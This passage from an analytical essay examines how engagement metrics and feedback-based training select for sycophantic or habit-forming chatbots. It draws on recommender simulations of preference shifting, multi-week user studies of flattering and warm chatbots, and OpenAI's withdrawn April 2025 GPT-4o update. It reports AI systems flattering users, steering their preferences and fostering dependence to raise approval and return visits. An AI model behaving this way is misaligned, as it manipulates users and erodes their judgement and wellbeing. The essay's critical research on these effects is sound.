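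Reusing the same groups is a more serious problem. Suppose a company tests a habit-forming version on one group in spring and gives the same group its successor in summer, while the control group stays the same. The successor would then get credit for habits formed in spring, even if it is no better than the control version. The group would be like a simulated environment that keeps its learner, and the correlation that random assignment removed would return. In a holdout, the company also keeps a group fixed, but does so deliberately to measure the accumulated effect.

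### Longer planning in simulated recommenders

So far, the long-horizon behaviour has come from selection among short-sighted learners. Developers can also train a system to plan ahead. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated how this affects users' preferences in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, comparing a recommender trained to maximize long-run engagement with a *myopic* one, trained only on immediate engagement.

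The simulated users drift towards preferences that they expect to be easier to satisfy, given what the recommender has shown them. With certain preferences they also choose less randomly, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. The long-horizon recommender pushed users strongly towards one range of such preferences, and the myopic one pushed them the same way, but less.

The researchers scored the recommended items by users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. They also trained a second pair of recommenders on all three scores, weighted equally.

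| Score | Myopic, trained on engagement | Long-horizon, trained on engagement | Myopic, trained on all three | Long-horizon, trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

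Looking further ahead made each recommender better at its training objective. When trained on engagement, the long-horizon version got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon version, by recommending items that users would hardly have liked at the start. When trained on all three scores, the long-horizon version had the highest combined score of the four recommenders. A company that compared the two engagement-trained versions on total engagement would pick the long-horizon one, which changed its users more.

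The researchers chose settings in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they note that this may not be true of all real systems. The simulation therefore shows that the effect can happen, but not how common or large it is. A planning system can also search for ways to influence people, which selection between existing versions cannot do.

Carroll and colleagues later distinguished three effects of a longer horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible, since some take many steps. It also gives the benefits of influence time to outweigh the drawbacks, and it can reveal harm that would go unnoticed over a shorter one.

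Their example of the second is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The first one a recommender shows him scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and every later one scores +100. Over $H$ steps the total is

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2),$$

so converting Bob breaks even at two steps and pays from the third. They prove a more general result for a simplified system in which a user can change only once and never back. If the average reward available after the change is higher than before it, judged by the user's preferences at the time, every optimal strategy over a long enough horizon brings the change about. The system pays the cost of changing the user once and collects the benefit on every later step.

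Their example of the third is clickbait, which brings a quick gain and a slow loss. A recommender with a one-step horizon always shows it, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. Harmful influence can occur with either a short or a long horizon, so Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the horizon can't guarantee its removal.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have since tested how language models treat the future, but to answer different questions. *Coopshift* (2026) tested models on seven games that involve cooperation. The researchers told a model either that the current round was the last, or that there was a 99% chance of another and it should maximize its long-run points. The past record and the payoffs stayed the same. The change in instructions raised or lowered cooperation depending on the game and the version of the model.

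In another test, the "Myopic Reward" questions by Perez and colleagues (2022), a model chooses between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reuses these questions and checks whether the model's final answer is the short-sighted option.

Both tests measure what a finished model does when a prompt mentions the future, whereas Krueger and colleagues' unit tests measure whether a training procedure produces models that invest in the future unprompted. To repeat the unit tests with language models, one would train several models on immediate reward alone, repeatedly copy the highest scorers, and check whether the models begin to sacrifice immediate reward for later reward.

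## Whether flattery brings users back: experiments over days and weeks

The same flattery can win an assistant immediate approval and lasting influence. If people enjoy praise today and gradually come to rely on the assistant that gives it, a short test and a long one will pick the same version. The invented comparison separated these effects by using two assistants, a flattering one that lost its appeal over time and a habit-forming one that gained influence.

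Several experiments since 2025 bear on whether flattery brings users back. Unlike product tests, each either ended after a single conversation or told participants when to come back.

### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models approved of users' reported actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to their 2025 preprint of the same title, the researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

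People who talked to the approving chatbot felt more in the right afterwards, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, thought its answers were better, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. That 13% is a difference of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, roughly from 4.7 to 5.3, in what people said a few minutes after the conversation, not a difference in actual visits. A company that asked its users this question would mostly be measuring immediate approval, even though the question is about the future.

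The comparison is also more extreme than a typical product test, because the other chatbot told people they had behaved badly, while a company usually compares two fairly agreeable versions. Some of the gap may come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for praise. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

In another of the experiments, 801 people imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply labelled as coming from an AI or a person. The AI label lowered their inclination to return by 0.67 points, but approval in the reply changed their view of the quarrel just as much under either label. A fall in return visits would therefore not prove that an assistant had lost its influence. Nobody followed up with the participants, so it is unknown whether their views lasted.

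### Twelve conversations in three weeks

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. All three chatbots used GPT-4o, and a second step removed any leftover praise or agreement from the neutral one's replies. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics where their plans might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations.

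Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to the chatbot and to close friends and family. They still favored friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (p = 0.034). This is a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It appeared early and persisted for all three weeks, so it looks more like an immediate, lasting preference than a novelty effect, which would have shrunk, or a slowly forming habit, which would have grown.

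The feeling of being understood by the chatbot started higher in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group and rose faster, while ratings of mood and certainty stayed flat or declined slightly. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, scoring 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.022). The groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with others or how well understood they felt by them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that other people seemed less satisfying in comparison with a chatbot that understood so readily. Alternatively, the chatbot may have turned participants against the people they were discussing, but the researchers' separate experiment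 with 1,099 people found no increase in blame after one conversation. They had preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

In a separate choice study, 500 people tried all three chatbots for three turns each, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third in an even split. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

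Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants to come back, so their study did not measure whether people would return on their own. The median pay was $12 an hour, with a $10 bonus for finishing all 12 sessions, and 84% of those with a chatbot finished. Completion rates did not differ significantly between the groups, but this is weak evidence about flattery, because the pay gave even bored participants a good reason to stay and the groups were small. With about 340 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 percentage points. For comparison, in the live test of the mental health chatbot Ash, the new model raised the share of users who came back within a week by 2.6 percentage points.

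Flattery might even reduce some visits. In a further experiment with 592 people, those who had discussed a problem with the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to feel that they had talked it through enough. They also expected it to take more effort to make a friend or partner understand. Someone who feels finished with a problem has less reason to raise it again with anybody, including the chatbot, but may go to the chatbot first with the next one. A two-day test might record only the missing visit about the first problem, and not the later visit about the next. These effects on visits are inferred, because the researchers asked only about expectations.

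### Liking fades faster than attachment

Psychologists distinguish *liking* something, which means getting pleasure from it, from *wanting* it again. The two normally go together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. With a chatbot, wanting can take the form of *attachment*, which shows in sadness when conversations end or a wish to talk between sessions. If liking and attachment separate over time, a thumbs-up will measure liking, while return visits may partly measure attachment.

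Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed both for four weeks. They varied how much a chatbot sought a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated emotion, claims about its own life and signs of personal interest. They controlled this with a *steering vector*, a pattern they could add to the model's internal activity to make it warmer, or subtract to make it cooler, in adjustable amounts. About 2,000 British adults talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half debated government policy.

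This model became more sycophantic as it became warmer, although warmth of this kind is distinct from sycophancy. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 37% at the coolest setting tested to 89% at the warmest, but the settings used with participants covered a slightly narrower range. We therefore can't tell from the trial how much of each effect came from flattery and how much from jokes or made-up memories.

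The table compares the warm versions with the cool ones, in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Rating | Average lead of the warm versions | How the lead changed over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 | Fell from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not significant) | No significant change |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 | Shrank |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | 6.0 | Grew, mostly in the last week |

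The warm versions' lead in engagement shrank because their rating fell by 0.17 points per session while the cool versions' rating rose by 0.19. Even so, the average participant became more reluctant to lose a warm chatbot, judging by sadness at the end of the week.

The growth in sadness is less certain than the decline in liking. Each Friday, participants said whether they felt sad that their conversations were over for the week, and in the fourth week the conversations were over for good. Much of the late rise in sadness may be a reaction to the study ending. But people with cool versions faced the same ending, so warmth still seems to have caused the steeper rise among those with warm versions (p = 0.045).

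Kirk and colleagues also looked for behavioural signs of attachment. At the end, participants could spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. This share did not differ significantly between the warm and cool versions overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coolest one. But people with warm versions scored 5.8 points higher on their intention to seek AI companionship in future. Warmth had no such effect a month later in a parallel trial where participants had only one session, so a test that gave each user a single conversation would probably have missed this effect.

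For most people, liking and attachment moved together. Both rose in 45% of participants and both fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without growing more attached, and 23% grew more attached while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cool one, one more person ends up in this last group. They used a one-sided test, which makes a significant result easier to get. An average over all users could easily hide an effect on one person in 23.

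Engagement and attachment both peaked at the moderately warm setting, 0.5 on the researchers' scale, and were lower at the warmest setting, 1.0. The typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3. If these results carry over to products, repeatedly selecting for ratings would produce a model about as warm as selecting for attachment would.

Warmth neither improved nor worsened participants' emotional and social health over the four weeks. Participants felt better immediately after talking to a warm version, but this benefit shrank too.

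The results differ from those of Ibrahim and colleagues in one respect. The feeling of being understood fell in Kirk and colleagues' British trial and rose in Ibrahim and colleagues' American one. Agreement with the user's own plans may keep its appeal longer than simulated friendship, or GPT-4o may have been better at making people feel understood than Kirk and colleagues' modified Llama 3.1. The trials also differed in topics and schedules, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. Kirk and colleagues paid people to attend, and 91% of those who started reached the final session.

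### Heavy users

A trial by OpenAI and MIT came closer to voluntary use, since people could talk for as long as they liked. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to one of three kinds of topic. The text group averaged 4.35 minutes a day, less than requested, while the neutral voice group averaged 5.56 and the expressive voice group 6.16.

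These differences come from a randomized comparison, but the link between heavier use and worse outcomes is only a correlation. People who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier at the end, socialized less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores near the start. Heavy use may have caused this, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might also have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they can't say whether using one at all made people better or worse off.

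They also report that, among people with equal daily use, those who used a voice version were less dependent than those who used text. This comparison isn't fully randomized either. Six minutes a day was typical with the expressive voice but unusually long with text, so matching people on time compares ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users, who might have been more dependent with any version.

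In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who used Character.AI by choice and were not paid to keep using it. On this platform, people talk to fictional characters and companions. The researchers reached 439 of them again about a year later, and 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using it. Those who had made the chatbot a larger part of their daily lives at the start were more likely to have continued. Using it for companionship or confiding in it did not predict continued use, which suggests that an established routine may matter more than the kind of relationship.

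Users with more intensive chatbot habits at the start tended to keep them, and those habits were associated with slightly lower well-being a year later. The researchers attribute the link mainly to lower in-person social contact, because the remaining link was not statistically significant once they accounted for contact (p = 0.074). But by their own estimates, contact explains only about a quarter of the link. They also measured later chatbot use, social contact and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell whether using the chatbot led people away from their friends or loneliness led them to the chatbot. Only 37% of the original group answered the second survey, and the most intensive users were less likely to respond. The researchers adjusted for this, but they can't know how the people who didn't respond were doing.

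The panel records real continued use, but flattery was not randomly assigned. The same is true of the chat logs involving delusions, in which Moore and colleagues found longer conversations after romantic messages. Neither source can therefore establish whether the chatbot's behaviour kept people talking.

### Two days or three weeks

The table shows what a company would have seen if it had run these experiments as product tests and stopped after two days or after three weeks. The engagement figures assume that the ratings changed steadily from session to session.

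| Experiment and measure | After two days | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues: feeling understood by the chatbot | Sycophantic version ahead | Further ahead |
| Ibrahim and colleagues: turning to the chatbot rather than to people | Probably ahead, though the first reading came after a week | Ahead by 0.37 points |
| Ibrahim and colleagues: satisfaction with social life | Too early to tell | Lower (5.51 against 5.70) |
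| Kirk and colleagues: engaging | Warm versions ahead by almost 11 points | Ahead by 6 points |
| Kirk and colleagues: sadness when conversations end | First reading not yet taken | Ahead, with most of the growth still to come |

The shorter and longer tests would both favour the sycophantic or warm version on every measure that resembles a product metric. The longer test would show a smaller lead in engagement and a larger one in feeling understood. If the engagement lead kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear in the seventh week, long after most tests have stopped, but it could also level off before then.

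A test that runs into the third week can detect a drop in social satisfaction that a two-day test can't. However, the company would find it only by asking users, since they saw their friends as often as before.

These experiments give little sign that pleasing and influence compete. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's interest in the chatbot seems to have shifted from enjoyment towards attachment, while the version they preferred stayed the same. Return visits might not show such a shift at all. Suppose, for example, that one assistant combines the two invented effects from the earlier comparison: a 1% gain from enjoyment that halves every 14 days, and a habit that builds towards 1% with a half-life of 30 days.

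| Day | Gain from enjoyment | Gain from habit | Total gain in daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95% | 0.02% | 0.97% |
| 14 | 0.50% | 0.28% | 0.78% |
| 30 | 0.23% | 0.50% | 0.73% |
| 90 | 0.01% | 0.88% | 0.89% |

The total gain never falls below 0.7%. A company watching daily active users would see a fairly steady gain, even though its source changes from almost entirely enjoyment on the first day to almost entirely habit on the ninetieth.

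### Perhaps the help is good

People may also return to an agreeable assistant because it helps them. Participants in the three-week study found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one. In a statistical analysis, perceived helpfulness accounted for 48% of the sycophantic chatbot's effect on where people would turn for advice, feeling understood for 59%, and better mood for 34%. These add up to more than 100% because the feelings overlap, so they aren't separate shares. Ibrahim and colleagues also couldn't assign the feelings at random, and people who already preferred the chatbot might have rated it higher on everything.

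Other results count against this explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 391 people about particular kinds of support after one conversation. The sycophantic chatbot scored much higher for emotional support and recognition of people's strengths, but no higher for practical advice and new perspectives. Kirk and colleagues' warm versions increased people's attachment even though people didn't find them any more helpful.

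Ratings of helpfulness are a poor guide to actual help because flattery can raise them. In two of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants took the role of someone whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and they still rated the approving reply as better. But feeling understood can also be a benefit. A man who is too ashamed of his debts to tell anyone may need some reassurance before he can look at the figures. If he returns the next day to make a repayment plan, it is hard to say whether the flattery or the help brought him back.

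To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary flattery, hold the quality of advice constant, and see who returns without being paid. A limited search found no published study that does this. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses a suitable pair of chatbots. One imitates the normal level of sycophancy in products like ChatGPT, and the other has the same instructions plus one to help people feel confident in the way they are leaning. But each participant talked to both, so if someone came back later, researchers could not tell which chatbot was responsible. The nearest real case is OpenAI's test of its GPT-4o update, which gave different versions to ordinary users and tracked their use.

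A more informative experiment would also vary the quality of the advice, using four arms that combine sound or weaker advice with a plain or flattering manner. Researchers could use an older model for the weaker advice, so that nobody got deliberately bad answers, and check its quality on problems with known solutions. The invented percentages below show the share of users who might return after a month under three explanations.

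| Explanation | Sound, plain | Sound, flattering | Weaker, plain | Weaker, flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the quality of help matters | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Flattery attracts people as well | 40% | 44% | 30% | 34% |
| Flattery hides weak advice | 40% | 40% | 30% | 38% |

The third pattern would be the most worrying for a company that relies on retention, because flattery would bring people back only where the assistant served them worse. This pattern would probably be strongest in personal matters, where users can't easily check the advice.

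By the rule of thumb for statistical power, a test needs about 2,400 users in each arm to detect a 4-point difference, seven times as many as each group had in the three-week study. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 9,600 per arm. Academic researchers would struggle to recruit that many people without paying them to return, but a large chatbot company could run the test on a small fraction of its users.

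## The launch decision: GPT-4o in April 2025 and the growth targets around it

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. In two blog posts explaining these decisions, it blamed short-term feedback. Seven months later, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on the New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to four employees, users had also come back to the flattering version more often.

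### What training rewarded

OpenAI fine-tunes a chat model on example answers and then trains it with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, and training makes the answers that score well on several reward signals more likely. These signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

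OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but a simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an answer the score $P$, the thumbs signal gives it $T$, and training rewards

$$(1-w)P + wT.$$

An honest answer gets $P = 0.8$ and $T = 0.3$, and a flattering one gets $P = 0.6$ and $T = 0.9$. With a weight of 15% on thumbs, the honest answer scores 0.725 and the flattering one 0.645. At 30%, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.69. Two changes that each moved 15% of the weight towards what users like would therefore look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make the model favour flattery. OpenAI suspects something similar happened with the update, which combined changes to feedback, memory and training data that had each looked beneficial by itself.

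GPT-4o's training probably used other user feedback besides thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI trained updates on millions of comparisons in which users chose between two slightly different answers. Users give both kinds of feedback within seconds of an answer, so this part of training rewarded immediate approval. OpenAI doesn't list return visits among its reward signals.

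Training may not explain all of the flattery. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update first launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour. If OpenAI changed that message between the test and the launch, test users saw a different assistant from the one the public got. OpenAI doesn't say in either post whether it changed the message.

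### What the test selected

Engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and gave them to some users in an A/B test. The best performer was known inside the company as HH. The table combines OpenAI's account with the employees' to show how the update did at each stage.

| Stage | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
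|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users | Among the best candidates |
| Expert testing | Staff's impressions from using the model | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side choices, usage patterns | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |

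OpenAI had no launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance and the mirroring of users' feelings, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

The good ratings in the A/B test were weak evidence of quality, because OpenAI had trained the model on the same kind of feedback. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will normally get more of them, whether or not its answers have improved. But as far as OpenAI's account shows, training had not directly rewarded return visits, so the higher return rate could easily have looked like independent confirmation that HH was more useful.

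The employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing and some worried more about the change in tone and style. The two accounts may describe the same complaint, since excessive praise is also a matter of tone.

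OpenAI had good numbers, but a few experts had doubts. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI had cited user preference before, when it updated GPT-4o in August 2024. It wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that experiments and feedback had shown users tended to prefer the new version, and admitted that it couldn't say exactly how the responses differed. A company that launches updates because users prefer them can select a trait without knowing what it is.

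### From launch to rollback

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. In the release notes, OpenAI called the changes subtle and described the model as more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said the idea had potential.

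OpenAI spent two days monitoring usage, user feedback and internal signals. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday, 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries reports a fall in retention. The company reversed its decision after public complaints and an internal review. HH had been the default for only about three days, too short a time for a slow loss of users to appear, so the episode doesn't show that flattery makes people leave.

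The same model did well in a test and badly in public, possibly because averages can hide a small group of angry users. Suppose one user in 500 dislikes the new tone enough to complain. A test arm with 100,000 users would contain 200 such people, who would barely affect the average rating. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a full launch would reach a million such people.

A full launch also lets users compare notes. Someone in a small test who hears that his business plan is brilliant is unlikely to find out that the assistant tells everyone the same. After the launch, people posted their conversations, and the praise meant less once users saw that others got it too. This explanation is conjecture, but if it is right, the effect would violate the A/B testing assumption that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which version other people get.

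### Short-term feedback and daily returns

OpenAI wrote in its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. This diagnosis is mainly about how OpenAI trained the model. The company chose among the finished candidates partly by their return rate, a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, so the post does not contradict the employees' account. Training can produce flattery by rewarding immediate approval, and a test can then favour the flattering candidate because people come back to it.

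The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes the investigation as showing that OpenAI optimized the chatbot specifically to boost interaction rates. The employees' statements support a narrower claim, that users were also more likely to return daily to HH, the version that won the test.

It is also unclear whether people came back for the flattery. HH had other changes that could have brought them back, including changes to memory, fresher data and better problem-solving in science and maths. Trials of sycophantic and warm chatbots over several weeks make it plausible that flattery had some effect, but researchers paid those participants to return.

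The time horizon also remains uncertain because ratings and return visits both favoured HH, so OpenAI didn't face a conflict between metrics like the one in Chai's tests. It had to choose between its metrics and its testers' judgement. That decision shows how much weight it gave to measurement, but not whether it would have put return visits above ratings.

### How long the test could have been

OpenAI has not published the length of the HH test or the size of its effects, but the release dates suggest a limit on the length. The previous version, known internally as GG, came out in late March, and the release notes date that update to 27 March, four weeks before HH began to roll out. If GG was the control arm, the test lasted at most four weeks, and nobody in it could have reached day 30. It was probably shorter, because candidates have to pass other checks first. But OpenAI hasn't said which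 version it used as the control, and a test against an older model could have started earlier.

If the one-month half-life estimated for social media also applied to ChatGPT, which is a guess, a four-week test would capture 48% of a slow effect.

Even if we knew the test's exact length, we couldn't tell what OpenAI selected for. Suppose the test had run for 14 days and HH had raised daily use by 0.5% on the last day. With the half-lives from the earlier invented example, at least three explanations would fit that figure.

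| Why people came back | Gain on day 14 | Gain on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| They enjoyed the flattery, which then wore off | 0.50% | 0.05% |
| The assistant was more useful | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| They were forming a habit | 0.50% | 1.36% |

The test's daily figures would help tell the three cases apart, because the gain would fall over time in the first, hold steady in the second and rise in the third. The size of the effects also matters. If HH raised thumbs-ups by 10% and daily returns by only 0.1%, the ratings probably made the stronger impression in the launch meeting. If it raised returns by 2%, that alone could have decided the launch.

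### The version that OpenAI restored

GG was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote after the HH launch that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these updates included GG. OpenAI restored GG anyway because reverting to an earlier version would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

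OpenAI adjusted the restored model's system prompt, but its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does. People therefore kept using a somewhat flattering assistant through the spring and summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Interviews and case reports like these can't show how many of the crises would have happened with a less agreeable model.

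OpenAI's return to GG also points to a weakness in comparing each version only with its predecessor. If GG was already too flattering, a test of HH against GG would measure only the flattery that HH added. Once OpenAI had withdrawn HH, GG looked like the sensible alternative.

A small number of people became strongly attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI planned to retire it in February 2026, the company said 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write of hundreds of millions, so the true number may have been higher. These people were attached to the versions of GPT-4o they had used for months, not to HH. They may have valued its writing or manner as much as its tendency to agree with them, and some complained that its successor was cold. Losing all of them would have lowered daily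 use by at most 0.1%, which a company could easily miss in its total figures.

### From return rates to a growth target

OpenAI did not always track how often people used its products. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to count hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. The decision was controversial because researchers had judged their work by how impressive it was and did not see why usage should matter. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important metric.

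A company-wide target can affect a launch even if no launch rule mentions it. Teams look for and build more changes that might help meet the target, and a gain in return visits becomes a stronger argument in the launch meeting. This is a general account of how targets work, and no published document shows each step at OpenAI.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

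A 5% increase is large for a product of ChatGPT's size. If each new release raised daily use by 0.7%, OpenAI would need seven releases to reach it. But daily active users include newcomers, so advertising, expansion into new countries or a popular image feature could contribute without any change in the assistant's manner. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that OpenAI made the goal a launch criterion. They published before the deadline, so their account doesn't show whether OpenAI met the goal.

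A growth target with a deadline also has a horizon, which shrinks as the deadline approaches. The table shows how much each of the two invented assistants, one flattering and one habit-forming, would add to daily use on 31 December, depending on when the company launches it. Their half-lives are the same as before.

| Launch date | Flattering version | Habit-forming version |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October | 0.02% | 0.83% |
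| 1 December | 0.23% | 0.50% |
| 17 December | 0.50% | 0.28% |

In October, building users' habits does more to meet the target than flattering them, but by the week before Christmas flattery does more. With these numbers, the switch comes about 20 days before the deadline. Managers who expect a new target in January may care about effects after the deadline, which would make this switch less pronounced.

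### What companies say they optimize

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". When Hill and Valentino-DeVries asked about return visits, OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong repeated the position from the company's August 2025 post that such visits show ChatGPT is useful. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

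Ignoring time spent removes one reason to prolong conversations. But OpenAI doesn't explain in the post how it would measure whether people had done what they came for, which it says it cares about more than return visits. Return visits are easy to count, so they may carry more weight in practice.

OpenAI also argues in the post that if ChatGPT genuinely helps people, they will want it to do more and will subscribe for the long term. But people who have come to depend on it may subscribe for just as long.

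Advertising could change the incentive. A subscriber pays the same fee whether she opens the assistant daily or twice a month, as long as she doesn't cancel, but an advertiser pays only if she sees the advertisement. A company that earns more from advertising therefore has a stronger reason to want frequent visits. This is an inference from how the two kinds of payment work, not evidence of what OpenAI has done.

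Other companies' metrics are known mainly from their research. Meta's researchers call engagement the main measure of success for its social chat models, and Chai first used conversation length, then retention. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had a test for sycophancy by 2022, three years before OpenAI added one to its launch process. But such a test measures how a model behaves, not which metrics a company uses to choose between versions that pass.

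### Which promises OpenAI kept

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to test for sycophancy before launches. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, including problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good.

The testing is the best documented of the three. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower scores are better, the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic answers was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users.

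OpenAI had therefore changed both what training rewarded and what the test measured. The results are OpenAI's own, and the offline score partly measures how well the model learned what it was trained to do. The lower rate in real traffic is more convincing. OpenAI doesn't report alongside it whether GPT-5 users came back more or less often, which would have helped show whether reducing flattery made people use the product less.

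OpenAI kept testing for sycophancy as it adjusted the model's tone. Dataconomy (2025) quotes the company's statement that GPT-5's optional personalities met or exceeded its bar on internal sycophancy tests. After users found GPT-5 too formal, OpenAI made it warmer and said that tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous personality. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, on OpenAI's forum, a user quoted that announcement and complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in answers where it hadn't before. Comparison with the previous personality, like testing HH against GG, can miss a series of small increases that add up, a problem that a fixed bar avoids.

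It is harder to check from outside whether a bad result can block a launch. OpenAI's release notes show that in June 2025 it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after launching it, because automated monitoring had found more flagged content. But the notes would probably not mention a version that OpenAI had stopped before launch for being too flattering.

A veto also doesn't change the time horizon over which a company judges the remaining candidates. Suppose three candidates have sycophancy scores of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09 and raise daily use by 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.6%. A limit of 0.06 excludes the third. If the company then chooses by daily use, it will pick the second, the more sycophantic of the two left.

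Some behaviour that keeps people talking might not count as sycophancy. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". A teaser doesn't flatter the user, but it gives them a reason to send another message. OpenAI doesn't say how the phrasing arose. User feedback may have encouraged it, or the model may have learned it from its training text.

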